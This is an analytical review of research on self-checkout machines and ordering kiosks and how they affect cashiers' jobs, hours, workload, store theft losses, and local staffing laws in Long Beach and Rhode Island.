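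Some of the gain came from faster scanning. Cashiers who no longer took payment scanned 10.9 percent faster, although the machine did not help with scanning. Gong and Png attribute this to the two tasks competing for a cashier's attention. At the ordinary tills, a cashier who scanned 1 percent faster took about 0.66 percent longer to collect the money. By their calculation, the gain from faster scanning was more than 60 percent as large as the time saved on payment itself. They could not rule out that customers behaved differently at the two kinds of till, but baskets were of similar size and value.

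In December 2014 the supermarket group had 471 full-time cashiers at 193 tills, who together earned 11.79 million Singapore dollars over the next year. Gong and Png estimated that cutting their number by 21 percent, or about 99 people, would save 2.48 million dollars a year and pay for the kiosks in 4.3 years. The group did not make such a cut during the experiment. The estimate is also somewhat generous, because cashiers who serve 21 percent more customers an hour need about 17 percent fewer hours to serve the same number. A cut of that size would be 82 cashiers, and the kiosks would take more than five and a half years to pay for themselves.

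Cashiers in the shops served about 200 customers a shift at either kind of till, but their transactions took 103 minutes in total at the kiosk tills, about a fifth less than the 128 minutes at the other tills. Their shifts were no shorter. When there were few customers, managers closed tills and the cashiers helped with packing at other tills or filled shelves.

The group later converted all its shops to the new format, partly to attract local people to cashier jobs because the government had restricted the hiring of foreign workers. An employer that struggles to fill vacancies can benefit from reducing the time cashiers spend at the till without dismissing anyone.

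### Seven supermarkets in the northeastern United States

Andrews's *The End of the (Checkout) Line* also describes hiring problems. Andrews studied an American chain that he calls SuperFood, which had about 200 shops and 30,000 employees. Over six months he interviewed the president of the local union and 15 managers in seven of the shops, and observed staff and customers.

The managers said that self-checkouts had not cut staffing. One who had run the tills when the machines arrived said she had scheduled "the same amount of hours" or more. Another said he would hire twenty cashiers the next day if he could. A third complained that starting pay of $6.60 an hour was too low to compete with fast-food restaurants. Managers also wanted an employee for every four machines, to prevent theft and deal with breakdowns.

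According to one manager, the company wanted no more than 17 or 18 percent of sales to go through self-checkout, close to the 19 percent of items in the 51-shop study. In the earlier example of a supermarket with 700 staffed checkout hours a week, moving 17 percent of the scanning to self-checkout would free 119 hours, but a single attendant would use 100 of them, leaving a net saving of 19 hours.

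The union contract also prevented the chain from removing employees from the payroll because of new checkout systems. According to one manager, head office told shops not to cut hours when the machines arrived but to wait for cashiers to leave. When someone who worked 20 hours a week left, the shop might not replace them, which saved those hours without cutting anyone else's.

This account is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing had changed, unless the two describe different periods. Hours could hold steady in the first months, while managers learned to run the machines, and then fall over a year or two as people left. A study as short as the one of the Korean office-supplies shops could miss much of that decline.

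Andrews supported the managers' view with national figures up to 2012. Supermarket employment fell in 2000–2004 and 2008–2010, which he attributes to recessions, and then recovered. However, these totals include butchers, bakers and shelf stockers, so a modest fall in cashier jobs could easily go unnoticed. The managers interviewed also have reasons to present their employer's decisions favourably, and their seven shops, all from one unionised chain, are not representative of American supermarkets, many of which have no union. The interviews are most useful for showing how a shop can reduce cashier hours without a layoff.

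### Ordering kiosks in Korean restaurants

There is more data from restaurants, where kiosks let customers order and pay without an employee. The kiosks handle the payment part of a cashier's job but involve no scanning. The conclusions of two Korean surveys differ on how the kiosks affect staff.

Yoon (2023), in *Technology adoption and jobs*, used annual government-funded surveys covering 12,224 restaurants between 2018 and 2021, 448 of which had kiosks. Most were small, averaging 1.5 full-time employees, 0.5 part-time employees and 0.4 unpaid family workers. Yoon compared restaurants with and without kiosks, adjusting for type of food, area, year, sales, customers and several other characteristics.

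Restaurants with kiosks did not have significantly fewer full-time or part-time employees, but they had 0.125 fewer unpaid family workers, or one fewer for every eight restaurants. The clearest replacement in those restaurants was customers doing work that unpaid relatives had done, which would not show up in a count of employees.

Part-time employees in restaurants with kiosks earned 14.7 percent less a month, or about 164,000 won ($148). Yoon interprets this to mean that kiosks make part-timers' work less valuable relative to full-timers' work. But monthly pay also depends on how many days people work. Part-timers in restaurants with kiosks worked about 6 percent fewer days, and in a smaller sample of closely matched restaurants they worked about 20 percent fewer days and earned about 24 percent less. The differences in days are not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance.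 If they are real, part of the gap in monthly pay comes from a cut in labour hours.

The finding of no effect on the number of employees is also uncertain. Yoon's estimate for full-time employees is an increase of 0.9 per restaurant with a standard error of 1.3, which is too imprecise to detect the loss of one full-time job. Each year's survey covered different restaurants, so Yoon could not compare the same restaurant before and after it bought a kiosk. Restaurants with kiosks were also much busier, averaging 195 visiting customers a day against 63 at those without. Basker and colleagues found a similar pattern at American petrol stations, where larger stations and those in states with higher minimum wages moved further into self-service. Adjusting for sales and customers helps, but a busy, growing restaurant may hire for reasons not recorded in the survey.

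A survey by the Korea Employment Information Service, a government body, points to a loss of jobs. QSR Media's *Digital kiosks in South Korea reduce restaurant staff by 11.5%* reports that 605 establishments with kiosks had 11.5 percent fewer sales and serving workers, or about 0.21 fewer each. Most of those affected were temporary or daily workers, while full-time positions rose by 0.09. Daum's *Computerized ordering crashes human employment* reports a smaller fall of 7.6 percent for ordering tablets, and adds that restaurants bought kiosks mainly to cut labour costs.

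The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Employment Information Service counted only sales and serving staff, whose work kiosks do, whereas Yoon counted all employees, including cooks. A loss of 0.21 workers is also well within the margin of error of Yoon's headcounts. Press reports suggest that the 11.5 percent figure is a simple before-and-after change. If so, it includes the effects of the pandemic and anything else that made restaurants cut staff.

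Labour hours probably fell by less than the 11.5 percent drop in headcount, because the remaining employees worked longer hours after kiosks arrived, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Kiosks helping to reduce staff at South Korean restaurants* (2024). The drop was 0.21 workers per restaurant, which implies an average of about 1.8 sales and serving staff beforehand. If those who stayed worked 13 percent longer, total hours would be unchanged.

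### Studies that do not count staff

Most of the many studies of self-service concern customers. *The Impact of Self‐Checkout Technology on Shopping Behavior in B2B Retail* (May 2026) is typical. It combines matching with difference-in-differences on till records, much as Kim and colleagues did, to measure how much and how often business customers buy, but it does not estimate the effect on employees.

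Some citations also make the evidence on staffing look stronger than it is. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier works as showing that self-service leaves staffing largely unchanged. One of them, Gao and Su's *Omnichannel Service Operations with Online and Offline Self-Order Technologies* (2017), is a theoretical model of restaurants. Its conclusions about employment follow from its assumptions about waiting and demand, not from restaurants' staffing records.

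The Shift Project's *Impacts of Self-checkout Machines in the Workplace* (2024), which uses worker surveys, links the machines to more understaffing. Understaffing depends on how much work there is as well as how many people a shop employs, so it is a different measure from staff numbers.

*Is the Cashier Industry Checked Out* (Sheil, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, compared the spread of self-checkout with cashier employment in US states and found a negative relationship that was not statistically significant. State-level data are easier to get than store records, but they combine shops that have the machines with shops that don't, so an effect of a few percent at the shops that adopted them would be hard to see.

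Of the shop studies, only Kim and colleagues measured the number of cashiers before and after self-checkouts arrived, and none measured paid hours. Basker and colleagues studied petrol stations, using census returns from about a third of all US stations. A large supermarket chain could produce a far better estimate than any of these from its own payroll and the dates each shop got its machines.

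## What happened to the work of the cashiers who stayed?

Even when a shop keeps nearly all its cashiers after installing self-checkouts, their work changes. In the shops that researchers have described, cashiers usually watch the machines on some shifts and run a staffed till on others, for customers who prefer one.

### The attendant's job

At a staffed till, a cashier serves one customer at a time and repeats much the same steps for each. A self-checkout attendant steps in mainly when something goes wrong. Often the problem is in the bagging area, where a scale checks the weight of each scanned item. If the weight does not match the item, the transaction stops until the attendant finds the cause and clears the error. The customer may have bagged something without scanning it, or may only have moved a bag. The transaction also stops for alcohol until the attendant checks the customer's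 age and approves the sale. If a customer scans something by mistake, usually only the attendant can remove it from the bill.

The most detailed account of this work is *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025), based on interviews with 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states. All had worked with self-checkout for at least a year and had also run staffed tills in the same shop. Moradi and colleagues found the first ten through a workers' rights organisation and an online forum for retail workers. Because this group might have been unusually hostile to the machines, the researchers recruited the other twelve through Facebook advertisements aimed at cashiers. The two groups gave similar answers.

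Having to help several customers at once was a major complaint. A cashier at a big-box store described running between machines to check IDs and apply discounts while other customers waited and managers wanted the queue to keep moving. The job could also be dull at quiet times. A cashier in rural Pennsylvania, whose older customers avoided the machines, tidied nearby displays to pass the time.

A self-checkout attendant can be busy one hour and have little to do the next. In an invented example, four machines each serve 20 customers in the busiest hour, and each customer takes half a minute of the attendant's time on average. The attendant is busy for 40 minutes of that hour, so customers who need help will often have to wait while the attendant helps someone else. If only ten customers use the machines in the next hour, the attendant has five minutes of work. Some of the cashiers liked this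 rhythm because the lulls gave them a break, while others preferred the steady work at an ordinary till.

Attendants also watch for theft while they clear errors. One grocery cashier said thieves worked in pairs, one setting off an alert to draw the attendant away from the other. Shops generally told staff not to confront suspects, and most of the cashiers had received little training in what to do instead. The same grocery cashier had been verbally abused twice on the day of her interview. One customer called her over to correct the price of some lemons, then swore at her when she asked about two unpaid items in the bag.

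Cashiers found ways to avoid such scenes. Some blamed the machine, for example by telling a customer who had walked out without paying that the card hadn't gone through. Others offered so much help that would-be thieves gave up. A worker at a home-improvement shop said that customers had abandoned whole carts of expensive goods after getting this kind of help. Moradi and colleagues note that better theft detection could make the job harder in one respect, because attendants can't blame a machine that everybody knows is accurate.

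Australian workers gave similar accounts in *Workers in Transition* (Andrejevic and Podkalicka, 2025), which reports interviews with 30 shop and warehouse employees in 2022 and 2023. Sixteen of them were affiliated with the shop workers' union that supported the research. Experienced workers said their contact with customers at the machines was largely limited to fixing problems and preventing theft. One attendant recorded walking five kilometres in an eight-hour shift, all within an area of 19 by 30 floor tiles. Samples this small show what kinds of problems attendants face, but not how common each is.

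### The staffed tills

Because customers with a few items tend to choose the machines, cashiers at the staffed tills are left with the big and awkward orders. Several cashiers interviewed by Moradi and colleagues found this work more tiring than before. They had to scan and bag large orders without help while customers in the queue watched and, in some big-box stores, managers timed them.

The extra strain probably comes less from scanning more items than from heavier goods, less help with bagging, fewer breaks between customers, and managers closing tills until the remaining ones are always busy. In the Singapore timings in the previous section, scanning an item took about 7 seconds and taking payment took about 8. Suppose that 55 percent of a shop's customers buy 5 items and the rest buy 15. A cashier who serves all of them without a pause scans about 459 items an hour. If the small baskets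 go to self-checkout, the same cashier scans about 478, only 4 percent more, and serves 32 customers an hour instead of 48.

Staffed tills in the Korean office-supplies shops seem to have become slightly less busy. After the machines arrived, each cashier handled fewer but larger sales, which together lowered sales per cashier by roughly 3 percent. A chain that cut more of its cashiers would leave the rest with harder shifts, so how tiring the work becomes depends on how many cashiers managers schedule as well as on the machines.

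Some cashiers also feel that the machine has become the standard for their own performance. *"All too human" or the emergence of a techno-induced feeling* (2022) draws on long interviews with 13 cashiers at a European supermarket who alternated between staffed tills and four self-checkouts. One said that a cashier could once make a two-euro till error every month and still be a good cashier, but that this no longer seemed true beside a machine that makes no errors. He recognised that the comparison was unfair, because customers make scanning mistakes at the machine and call an attendant to fix them. Another cashier told her manager that two eyes were not enough for four machines, and was told that she needed glasses.

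### Is it the machines or the thin staffing?

The largest survey on this question comes from the Shift Project, a research group at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco, that recruits hourly workers through Facebook and Instagram ads. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) uses the survey's data on workers at 135 large US retail and food companies to make three comparisons.

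| Groups compared | Workers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces with and without self-checkout | 14,778 | 29 percent against 23 percent of workers say theirs is always understaffed |
| Always understaffed workplaces and all others | 12,313 | 26 against 12 percent say customers rarely or never respect them; 25 against 11 percent say customers often or always bully them |
| Workplaces with and without self-checkout | 15,362 | With self-checkout, workers are 14 percent more likely to report the lack of respect and 12 percent more likely to report the bullying |

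The percentages in the last row are relative increases. About 15 percent of all workers report a lack of respect, so a 14 percent increase is only about two percentage points. Understaffing is much more strongly linked to how customers behave than self-checkout is.

Eom and Schneider conclude that self-checkout often leads to understaffing and so to more disrespect and bullying. As a rough check using their figures, if self-checkout raises the share of always understaffed workplaces by 6 points, and constant understaffing raises the share of workers who report disrespect by 14 points, then disrespect should rise by 6 percent of 14 points, or about 0.8 of a point. That is a little under half of the two-point difference in disrespect. The rest would have to come from problems with the machines themselves, such as false alarms and accusations of theft, or from other differences between the workplaces.

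This calculation assumes that each link is causal, which the survey can't establish. The three comparisons use different groups of workers, because only one wave of the survey asked about self-checkout, staffing and customers together. A better test would compare equally understaffed shops with and without the machines. Eom and Schneider don't report one. They adjusted for workers' characteristics, pay and schedules, but list no adjustment for the chain or type of shop, and both staffing and self-checkout vary widely. The share of workers who call their shop always understaffed ranges from 3 percent at the grocer Trader Joe's to 47 percent at the pharmacy chain CVS, and 58 percent of grocery workers have self-checkout at work, against 5 percent in clothing shops.

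Causation could also run the other way, since a shop that can't fill its vacancies has a good reason to buy machines. The Shift Project's own summary is more cautious and describes the results as associations.

Understaffed shops tend to have more safety incidents, whatever kind of checkout they use. Workers First Union's *Thousands of retail workers say understaffing is driving abuse, injury and quitting* (2026) reports a survey of 2,403 shop workers in New Zealand, in which 70 percent of those in always-understaffed shops had experienced a safety incident, compared with 30 percent in well-staffed ones. The union is campaigning for more staff, and frightened or angry workers may be more likely to call their shop understaffed, but the gap is wide.

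The Canadian union UFCW says that some companies deliberately understaff their tills and make employees direct customers to self-checkout machines (Ulrich, 2026, *The cost of convenience*). Where that is true, thin staffing is part of how the company introduces self-checkout, so a study that removed the effect of staffing would understate what the change did to workers.

### When the machine takes only the payment

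Gong and Png tested a "scan-only" checkout format in Singapore, in which the cashier scans and packs while the customer pays at a machine. Supermarkets in Japan and China also use this format. Cashiers in the study scanned 10.9 percent faster once they no longer took payment.

Gong and Png's explanation starts from the cost of effort, meaning how tiring or stressful it is to work harder. If taking payment uses up attention, each extra bit of scanning speed costs the cashier more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost of a little more scanning effort is

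Scanning effort + 0.5 × payment effort

and that the cashier speeds up until this cost reaches 10. With a payment effort of 2, scanning effort settles at 9, because 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 10. When a machine takes the payment, payment effort falls to zero and scanning effort rises to 10, an increase of 11 percent. The cashier finds the last bit of effort no harder than before.

The evidence for this is that payment took longer at the ordinary tills when cashiers scanned faster. A simple comparison of scanning and payment times would have hidden some of the effect, because cashiers hurry at both tasks when the queue is long. Gong and Png therefore looked at baskets with more packaged vegetables. These are quick to scan because their barcodes are always in the same place, but they should not affect how long payment takes.

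Slower cashiers gained most from the scan-only tills, so the differences between cashiers narrowed. Gong and Png found no sign that practice or tiredness explained the result, and help with packing explained very little of it. Less switching between tasks may account for some of the gain.

In the raw averages, cashiers were slower at the scan-only tills, scanning 14.0 items a minute compared with 14.7 at the ordinary ones. Gong and Png attribute this difference to a few extreme values. On a logarithmic scale, which gives such values less weight, cashiers were 6 percent faster at the scan-only tills. The figure of 10.9 percent comes from comparing each cashier with themselves at similar times of the week. Its margin of error runs from about 5 to 17 percent, so the gain is convincing but its exact size is uncertain.

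The new tills also seem to have been less stressful. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers*, a companion study, reports that cashiers' heart rates were 3.5 percent lower with the scan-only format. In a survey reported in *Automation, Deskilling, and Labor Supply* (Ong and Png, 2021), 83 percent of cashiers preferred the scan-only format. The median preference was worth 3.7 percent of monthly wages, or about 77 Singapore dollars a month for a cashier on average pay at the supermarket group in the experiment. Part of the reason is that cashiers often have to make up a shortage in the till from their own pockets, according to NUS Business School (2021).

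The evidence on stress differs greatly between scan-only tills and self-checkout, perhaps because they leave staff with different work. Cashiers at scan-only tills lose a task they dislike and still do routine work for one customer at a time, while self-checkout attendants are left with the exceptions. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Schneider said that a later paper found no evidence that sales technology such as self-checkout made older US service workers more satisfied or more likely to plan to stay.

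### Pay and hours

No study compares the wages of attendants with those of cashiers, and a comparison would mean little where the same people rotate between the two jobs. US wage statistics count both as cashiers. One union agreement, UFCW Local 663's *Letter of Understanding and Agreement*, covers the Linden Hills branch of the Wedge, a grocery co-operative in Minneapolis. It defines self-checkout duty as a variation of cashier work, comparable in skill and responsibility. Both are in the same wage structure, so a cashier earns nothing extra for watching several customers at once. Attendants there don't handle refunds or complaints, which remain with more senior staff.

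Cashiers in Singapore did not directly earn more for scanning 10.9 percent faster either, because they received a monthly wage and an annual bonus that depended on the whole group's profit. Png and Tan (2021), in *Cost of Cash*, found across several countries that cashiers' wages were higher where shoppers used more cash, which suggests that part of the wage compensates for handling it. If machines take the cash, employers may in the long run be able to fill the same jobs at lower wages, although the Singapore group used the easier job to attract local applicants.

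The evidence on hours is mostly anecdotal. The manager of a small convenience shop on a military base told Moradi and colleagues that they had asked to replace a retired employee and got a self-checkout instead, which a superior jokingly called the "third employee". At a health-food shop, the company cut the budget for checkout staff, but nobody's hours fell because the shop had never hired enough people to use the full budget. Both shops lost paid hours that no current employee was working. Only two of the 22 people interviewed had stopped working as cashiers, so these accounts largely leave out cashiers who lost their jobs or left because of shorter shifts.

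Schedules may have become less regular for reasons other than self-checkout. Andrejevic and Podkalicka describe software that predicts how many staff a shop will need and helps managers fit shifts to the forecast. They warn that it can favour younger, cheaper workers and leave others with fewer regular shifts. If a shop installs self-checkouts and this software in the same year, either could cut a cashier's hours, and the payslip would not show which one did.

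## Why are some retailers removing self-checkouts, and do staffing rules protect jobs?

Retailers bought the first self-checkouts mainly to save on wages, according to *Self Checkout*, a guide by ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that studies stock losses. Some retailers have since removed machines because they were losing too much stock. In Long Beach, California, most of the affected shops closed their self-checkouts after the city set a minimum number of staff to supervise them.

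### The retailer's calculation

A retailer weighing up self-checkout has to estimate five amounts:

Weekly gain = wages saved at staffed tills − attendants' wages − machine costs − extra shrink + profit from any change in sales

Shrink is stock lost to theft, error or damage, as a share of sales. In the best available study, it rose by an average of 0.26 percentage points of sales in the first year after self-checkouts arrived. For the hypothetical supermarket from earlier, with sales of $700,000 a week, that would be $1,820 a week. The supermarket saved 75 checkout hours a week, worth about $1,190, after paying one attendant, so it would lose about $630 a week even before paying for the machines.

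Different assumptions can reverse this result. If half the scanning time had moved to the machines instead of a quarter, the net saving would be 250 hours, or about $3,950, and the extra shrink would have to more than double to cancel it. The wage saving also leaves out payroll taxes and benefits. If the shop values missing goods at shelf prices, it overstates the loss when the person who took them would not have bought them.

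Changes in sales can matter just as much. If the shop keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales, a 0.4 percent rise in sales from shorter queues would cover the $630 shortfall. A 0.4 percent fall because customers dislike the machines would roughly double it.

### How much more stock goes missing

The best shrink figures come from the *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026* by University of Leicester criminologist Matt Hopkins. ECR Retail Loss commissioned it, and 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion supplied data. Losses rose by an average of 22 percent in the first year of self-checkout (University of Leicester, 2026) and were 33 percent higher in shops with the machines than in shops without them (The Grocer).

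The first figure is better evidence because retailers may put the machines in big, busy shops that lose more stock anyway. But it includes any general rise in theft during that year, and it covers only eight grocery retailers, with 1,300 shops, of the 39 companies. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026) reports both this sample and the 0.26 points. Everseen sells cameras that detect unscanned goods, so it benefits when losses look large, but here it is quoting Hopkins's figures. The 22 percent and the 0.26 points imply that losses rose from about 1.2 to 1.4 percent of sales.

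Missed scans were the most common problem. They occurred in 1 to 4.8 percent of self-checkout transactions and cost €2.50 each on average. Walkaways, in which a customer leaves without paying for anything, were rarer but cost €88 each.

Retailers do not know how much of this loss is theft, and their estimates of the malicious share range from 6 to 80 percent. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that ordinary people making everyday mistakes cause most of the loss, but the estimates vary too widely to confirm this. More than 80 percent of customers correct a missed scan when the screen asks them to check, though a thief who has been noticed might do the same.

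Mistakes become more likely as baskets grow, which helps explain why shops limit the number of items. In 2018 ECR Retail Loss analysed full re-scans of baskets that customers had scanned while shopping, and found a 60 percent chance of at least one error in a basket of 50 items. If every item is equally likely to cause an error, the chance is about 24 percent for 15 items and 17 percent for 10.

A retailer can also reduce the losses without removing the machines. One company's exit gates cut walkaways by 28 percent. According to Everseen, better training for attendants lowered shrink by 0.23 points, nearly as much as shrink rose on average after installation. Convenience Store (2026) reports that total losses in the study were no higher than in 2018, but The Grocer reports that losses at self-checkout have grown as a share of store sales. Both can be true if more goods now pass through the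 machines and shops have reduced other losses.

### Which retailers have pulled back

The biggest reversal was at Dollar General, a US discount chain, which removed self-checkout from about 12,000 stores in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout* (2026). Target limited its machines to customers with 10 items or fewer. Fortune (2023) reports that the British supermarket chain Booths removed them from most of its shops after customers complained. Walmart took them out of three stores in Albuquerque, New Mexico, but was adding more machines overall than it removed. *Rhode Island's Self-Checkout Law Could Become a National Model* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that some Walmart stores now reserve self-checkout lanes for paying members.

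Small shops have the least to gain from self-checkouts. A shop with one employee per shift may save no paid hours by installing them but still has the extra shrink. If it removes them, the employee goes back to the till and has less time to stock shelves, so removal can bring back cashier work without adding paid hours.

#### The 36 percent figure

In October 2026 TechSpot reported that 36 percent of surveyed retailers planned to invest in self-checkout that year, seven percentage points fewer than in 2025. The figure comes from *The 2026 Voice of the Retail Industry Survey* (2026) by Toast, which sells till systems. In April, Toast surveyed 340 decision-makers at US convenience stores, grocers and bottle shops, all from businesses with 16 or fewer locations, so the survey provides little evidence about chains the size of Walmart.

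The 36 percent is probably the share of these small businesses that have self-checkout, not the share that plan to invest in it. Toast lists the figure under a question about investing in technology, but describes the figures beside it, for barcode scanners and accounting software, as the share of retailers who use them.

The fall from 2025 is also uncertain, because with 492 respondents that year and 340 this year, a seven-point drop is barely larger than chance could produce. Reported use of barcode scanners also fell, by three points. Few shops give up barcode scanners, so some of these changes probably come from a different mix of respondents.

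#### Customers still use the machines

Broderick (2026), in *Self-checkout may be faster for shoppers, but it comes at a cost*, reported in October that more than half of transactions go through self-checkout in shops that offer it. Hopkins puts the share at 54 percent. Self-checkout brings in only 41 percent of sales, according to Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, so the average purchase at a staffed till is about 1.7 times as large as one at self-checkout.

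That gives a newer estimate of how much cashier work has moved to customers. The Singapore timings imply that customers now do about 43 percent of the scanning and payment work in these shops, if items cost the same at both kinds of till and customers buy five items at self-checkout and 8.4 at a staffed till. That is far more than the 19 percent of items in the American data from 2008 to 2011.

Santiago Gallino, a Wharton professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that he expects self-checkout to stay but expects some retailers to choose more carefully when and how they use it.

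### Cashierless stores

Shops that track goods by camera were supposed to remove the checkout. Amazon unveiled the first Amazon Go shop in Seattle in 2016. It planned to have 3,000 of them by 2021, according to ESM Magazine.

Amazon never came close to that number. It brought its Just Walk Out system to larger grocery shops, removed it from them in 2024, and announced in January 2026 that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops. Other businesses still use the system.

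TechSpot writes that Amazon admitted to having passed the work on to remote cashiers in India, a description Amazon disputed. Press reports in 2024 put the number of remote workers at about 1,000. Amazon replied that they mainly labelled recordings to train the software and checked only a small share of purchases. The reported number can't show how many people each shop needed, because the same workers served many shops and also helped to develop the system. US statistics would not count these workers, and would show fewer cashiers at Amazon's shops even if people abroad were doing part of the work.

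Very small unattended shops are still opening. Retail Customer Experience reported in October 2026 that Urban Value Corner Store, which runs shops in apartment buildings, had five autonomous locations and nine staffed ones. Many such sites might never have had enough customers to pay for a cashier, so unattended shops there would replace few existing jobs.

### What happened in Long Beach

Long Beach's rule is a useful natural experiment because the city, not the shops, chose when checkout staffing had to change. The rule took effect on September 21, 2025, and covers grocery and drug stores, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2025). A shop must have one employee for every three self-checkouts, and that employee may not do other work at the same time (California Workplace Law Blog, 2025). The shop must also keep a staffed till open. Customers may bring no more than 15 items to a self-checkout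 and can't buy certain locked-up goods there.

At least four shops owned by the supermarket group Albertsons closed their self-checkouts in response, according to LAist. Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, describes a memo that Long Beach published in August 2026, based on a survey of managers and company representatives from 13 affected shops. Ten of the 13 had closed their self-checkouts entirely, and the other three had restricted them. Several reported more staff at the checkouts. Some said the rule would influence whether they opened more shops in the city.

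The memo doesn't include labour hours, and closing the machines could have raised or lowered those hours. The table shows the hypothetical supermarket's options if it has six machines and one attendant, in which case the rule requires a second attendant.

| What the supermarket does | Staffed-till hours | Attendant hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 525 | 100 | 625 |
| Keeps the machines and adds an attendant | 525 | 200 | 725 |
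| Closes them and opens enough tills to replace them | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Closes them and moves the attendant to a till | 625 | 0 | 625 |
| Closes them and cuts the attendant's hours | 525 | 0 | 525 |

Closing the machines and reopening tills takes 25 fewer staff hours a week than adding an attendant, and it also ends the extra shrink. That leaves the owner little reason to keep the machines. The 15-item limit weakens the case further because it would send more customers to the cashiers. This may be why so many Long Beach shops shut theirs.

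The evidence in the memo best fits the middle of the table. More staff at the checkouts suggests that some shops added hours there, but managers also reported longer queues, so the shops may not have replaced all the capacity they closed. Adding 75 checkout hours may not add 75 hours of work across the shop, because a manager with a fixed wage budget could take those hours from shelf stocking or the deli counter.

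The warnings about future openings could matter more than any of this. If all 13 shops gained 75 hours a week, the total would be 975 hours, or 39 jobs of 25 hours. A single supermarket that never opened would cancel most of that gain, because it would have employed 28 cashiers as well as staff in other departments. Some of those jobs would reappear at the shops where its customers went instead, though perhaps outside the city. The memo records what managers said they were considering, and they have an interest in making the rule look costly.

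### Rhode Island and the laws that followed

Two nearby cities, Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, passed almost identical rules, which took effect in April and June 2026 (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026, *From Long Beach to Providence*). In October, San Francisco's board received a proposal to require one cashier for every three machines (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*).

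Rhode Island has passed the first statewide law on self-checkout staffing, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., Rhode Island General Assembly's *2026 -- H 7290 SUBSTITUTE A* (2026) requires a grocery store to run one staffed till for every three self-checkouts in operation. Employees who monitor the machines may not have other duties at the same time, but the law doesn't require a specific number of monitors.

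This rule is probably weaker for a large supermarket. The hypothetical supermarket still has about five staffed tills open on average, and its six machines require only two staffed tills. The law would affect a shop that runs nine machines with one cashier, but that shop could comply by switching some machines off. Earlier versions were stricter, with a 2023 bill requiring one staffed till for each machine and a 2025 bill requiring one for every two, according to Legal Newsline.

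The fines are also low. A first violation brings a written warning, and later ones cost four hours of a clerk's pay for each day, capped at $500, according to Rosenquist and Stilley. A shop that left a till unstaffed for the twelve hours a day covered by the ratio would save twelve hours of pay, about three times the daily fine. A shop that fails to correct violations also risks action under the state's consumer protection law, which may be the greater deterrent.

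### The union's case and the retailers' case

The United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the union that campaigned for these laws, says that self-checkout cuts cashiers' hours, leaves shops understaffed and makes customers work for free. UFCW also says that the machines cause 16 times as many lost sales as cashiers do, and that shops raise prices to cover the loss.

The 16-times figure comes from Grabango, which sold a rival checkout-free system, according to CSP Daily News' *Theft With Self-Checkout Amounts to 3.5% of Sales*. Grabango put self-checkout losses at 3.5 percent of sales, which implies about 0.2 percent with cashiers. If a shop moved 41 percent of its sales to machines with losses that high, its shrink would rise by about 1.3 points, roughly five times the 0.26 points Hopkins measured. A rise of 0.26 points is too small to raise prices noticeably, even if the shop passed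 on the whole cost.

The union's best argument for staffing rules concerns workload, since a rule can make the job better without creating more jobs. The secretary-treasurer of its Rhode Island branch said that members often had to watch too many machines (UFCW, 2026), and labour representatives interviewed for the Long Beach memo said the rule there had lightened the work. Cashiers have told researchers much the same about attending several machines at once.

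Retailers object to the reasons given for the rules as well as to the cost. Long Beach presented its rule as a measure against theft, and *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025) lists retail theft and public safety as the council's aims. Nate Rose, who speaks for California's grocers, told LAist that the theft argument was "a misnomer". The shrink figures show that shops do lose more with the machines and that attentive staff reduce the loss. But a retailer already pays for its own shrink, so it has a financial reason to hire any attendant who would save more than they cost. A staffing requirement therefore has to be justified by harms that fall on others, such as stress on staff or danger to customers.

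Retailers' complaints about the details are more convincing. Managers in Long Beach said the 15-item limit was hard to apply because the till counts pieces of fruit and bottle deposits as separate items. They also worried about lawsuits, since the rule lets people sue over alleged violations.

### What would show whether hours rose

The most useful data would be each shop's weekly paid hours by department, from at least a year before the staffing rule to a year after it. Till hours alone wouldn't show whether shifts had been moved from other departments, and headcounts wouldn't show changes in shift length. Researchers would also need each shop's sales, to account for changes in business, and the dates it closed its self-checkouts.

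Researchers could then use difference-in-differences to compare Long Beach shops with shops of the same chains in nearby cities without a rule. Costa Mesa and Santa Ana could serve as comparisons only until their own rules began. Shops just over the city line might gain customers who want a quick self-checkout and therefore add staff hours, which would make the Long Beach effect look too small or even negative. A wider comparison group would reduce this problem. Researchers would also have to count shop openings and closures separately, because a study of existing shops would miss a supermarket that a company decided not to build.

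The chains have these records, and a union benefit fund might have some of them if employers contribute for each hour worked. According to the City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026), the council plans to review its rule in 2027. It could ask for records of paid hours instead of managers' impressions. Rhode Island can still collect baseline data before January.

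## How much of the fall in US cashier jobs is due to self-checkout?

US employers had 3,089,410 cashiers in May 2025, about 546,000 fewer than at the peak in May 2018. Self-checkout spread during those years, but so did online shopping, and there was also a pandemic and a shortage of workers. Rough calculations attribute from a seventh to about half of the loss to self-checkout. National statistics can't narrow that range because they don't record which shops have self-checkouts.

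### The official count since 2000

The table shows two official series. The count of all cashiers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, starting with *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The exact figure for 2025 appears in Wagedex's *The Largest-Employment US Occupations and What They Pay (2026)* (2026), which republishes the bureau's data. The count of full-time cashiers comes from the household survey, as republished by FRED.

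| Year | All cashiers (employer survey) | Full-time cashiers (household survey) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,338,840 | 1,352,000 |
| 2003 | 3,462,010 | 1,378,000 |
| 2008 | 3,545,610 | 1,376,000 |
| 2011 | 3,314,870 | 1,343,000 |
| 2015 | 3,478,420 | 1,342,000 |
| 2018 | 3,635,550 | 1,390,000 |
| 2019 | 3,596,630 | 1,398,000 |
| 2020 | 3,333,100 | 1,088,000 |
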